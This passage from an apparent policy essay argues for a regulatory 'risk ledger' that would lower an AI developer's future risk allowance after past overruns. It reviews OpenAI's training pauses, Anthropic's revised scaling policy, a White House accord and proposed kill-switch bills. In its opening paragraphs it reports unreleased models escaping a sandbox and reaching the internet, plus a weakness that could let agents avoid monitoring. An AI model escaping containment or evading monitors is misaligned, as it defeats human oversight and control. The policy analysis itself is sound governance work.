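*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to escape during this second pause. The agents found unknown software flaws, and some agents reached the internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October.

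Ending the September pause depended on these repairs, and the reports mention no lower limit for the months that followed. Repairs may well do more for safety than offsetting past risk would, but a pause this short offsets almost none of it. At the rate in the example, 11 days without risk would offset 0.003 points. Offsetting 0.2 points through pauses alone would take two years, or longer if models already in use remained a danger.

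The repairs also need checking. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found several further weaknesses in a pilot review. One could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. With a ledger, assessors would have used the discovery to raise their estimates for the months when the weakness existed, even after OpenAI had fixed it.

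A company can change its own limit before anyone enforces it, as Anthropic did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a promise to delay development in two cases. The first is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it will delay only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. The second is when it needs to catch up with competitors that all have strong safety measures.

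Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace of development. That is a good argument against a ledger one company keeps for itself. It is weaker against a national ledger, because a debit for one developer would not raise the others' allowances, though the ledger would not cover foreign rivals.

The lead drafter of the new policy wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Anthropic had always been able to revise it. The drafter accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the policy called the move from an unconditional to a conditional promise "massive". Both are right, but Anthropic's ability to revise the policy matters more for a ledger, because a developer that writes its own limit can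 also reset it. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and by 8 July the company had amended the February version four times, though most of these changes were small.

The policy does contain the beginnings of a record. In each risk report, Anthropic must explain where its safeguards fell short of what it described in the previous report, and how this affected overall risk. It also promises to try not to weaken its safety goals simply because it can't meet them. But a bad report doesn't lower any limit for the next period.

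### Who could impose a lower limit

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 would do little to force later correction. Six companies agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to make sure problems are fixed. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is not legally binding, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. An auditor could find a fault and press the company to fix it, but the accord sets no risk allowance from which anyone could deduct an overrun. The government's new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

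*CENTRY* notes that the EU's AI Act prohibits some systems and permits high-risk ones if they meet requirements such as risk management. California's SB 53 sets thresholds for what counts as a catastrophic risk. Unlike a ledger, neither law limits the total risk a developer may take in a year, so there is no overrun to carry forward.

Several proposals in Congress would give the US government stronger powers:

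| Proposal | Who could act | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A reported incident |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the request of the Commerce Department | A near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Senate draft | The federal government | An unsafe model |

The first comes closest to what a ledger needs. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the department could order a slowdown as well as a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed a breach at Hugging Face, an AI platform. The bill might not have covered that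 breach, because it began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

Anthropic's proposal is much narrower. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. A developer that ran a large risk last year but has since repaired its safeguards would face no action under such a law, although a ledger would still show the debit. The Senate draft combines a power to block models with a duty of care for developers, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

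None of these bills had become law by the end of November 2026, and none is known to carry an overrun into later limits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory risk frameworks but calls the outcome uncertain under divided government. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the states may move faster. A state could in principle start a ledger, but the Senate draft and Anthropic's bill would override some state AI laws.

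A ledger would need a different kind of power from any of these, one that lets the regulator lower a developer's limit because of past excess without showing that the developer's current models are about to cause a disaster. The simplest way might be a licence for advanced training that states the allowance and the repayment rule, so that the developer would know the consequences of an overrun before training began.

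### An overrun that nobody can correct

If the overrun causes the catastrophe, the developer can't offset it later. In year 2 of the example, the chance of this was 0.3%. In the other 99.7% of cases, no catastrophe occurs, and offsetting the overrun in full lowers the risk over the next three years from about 0.3% to 0.1%. This doesn't undo the extra risk already taken in year 2. Gan similarly argues that later safety research can't erase an earlier breach of a monthly ceiling.

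Repayment also works only for small overruns. The allowances for years 3 to 5 total 0.3 points, so they can't absorb a larger overrun. If assessors had revised year 2 to 2%, the overrun would have been 1.9 points, more than six times that total. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 of 18 months, so the largest overruns would probably come when hardly any time is left to repay them.

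The regulator therefore needs a hard limit before each training run. It could refuse permission unless even the most pessimistic assessor puts the risk below 0.3%, the most that the remaining allowances could absorb. This would block some safe runs and give one extreme assessor a veto. Using the second-highest estimate would reduce that problem, but the regulator would sometimes ignore the only assessor who was right.

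Frequent checks would help too. If the excess of 0.2 points built up evenly over year 2, it grew by about 0.017 points a month. A monthly review could have stopped it after one or two months if the regulator had the power to halt the developer at once. OpenAI's pauses suggest that a company can halt its training quickly when it wants to.

A hard ceiling on the risk of each step can't replace the ledger. In Gan's scenario, a monthly ceiling guarantees only that the total risk stays below about 77% over 30 months, and he notes that a budget for the cumulative hazard would limit the total directly. But a budget without a ceiling would let a developer use its whole five-year allowance on a single training run.
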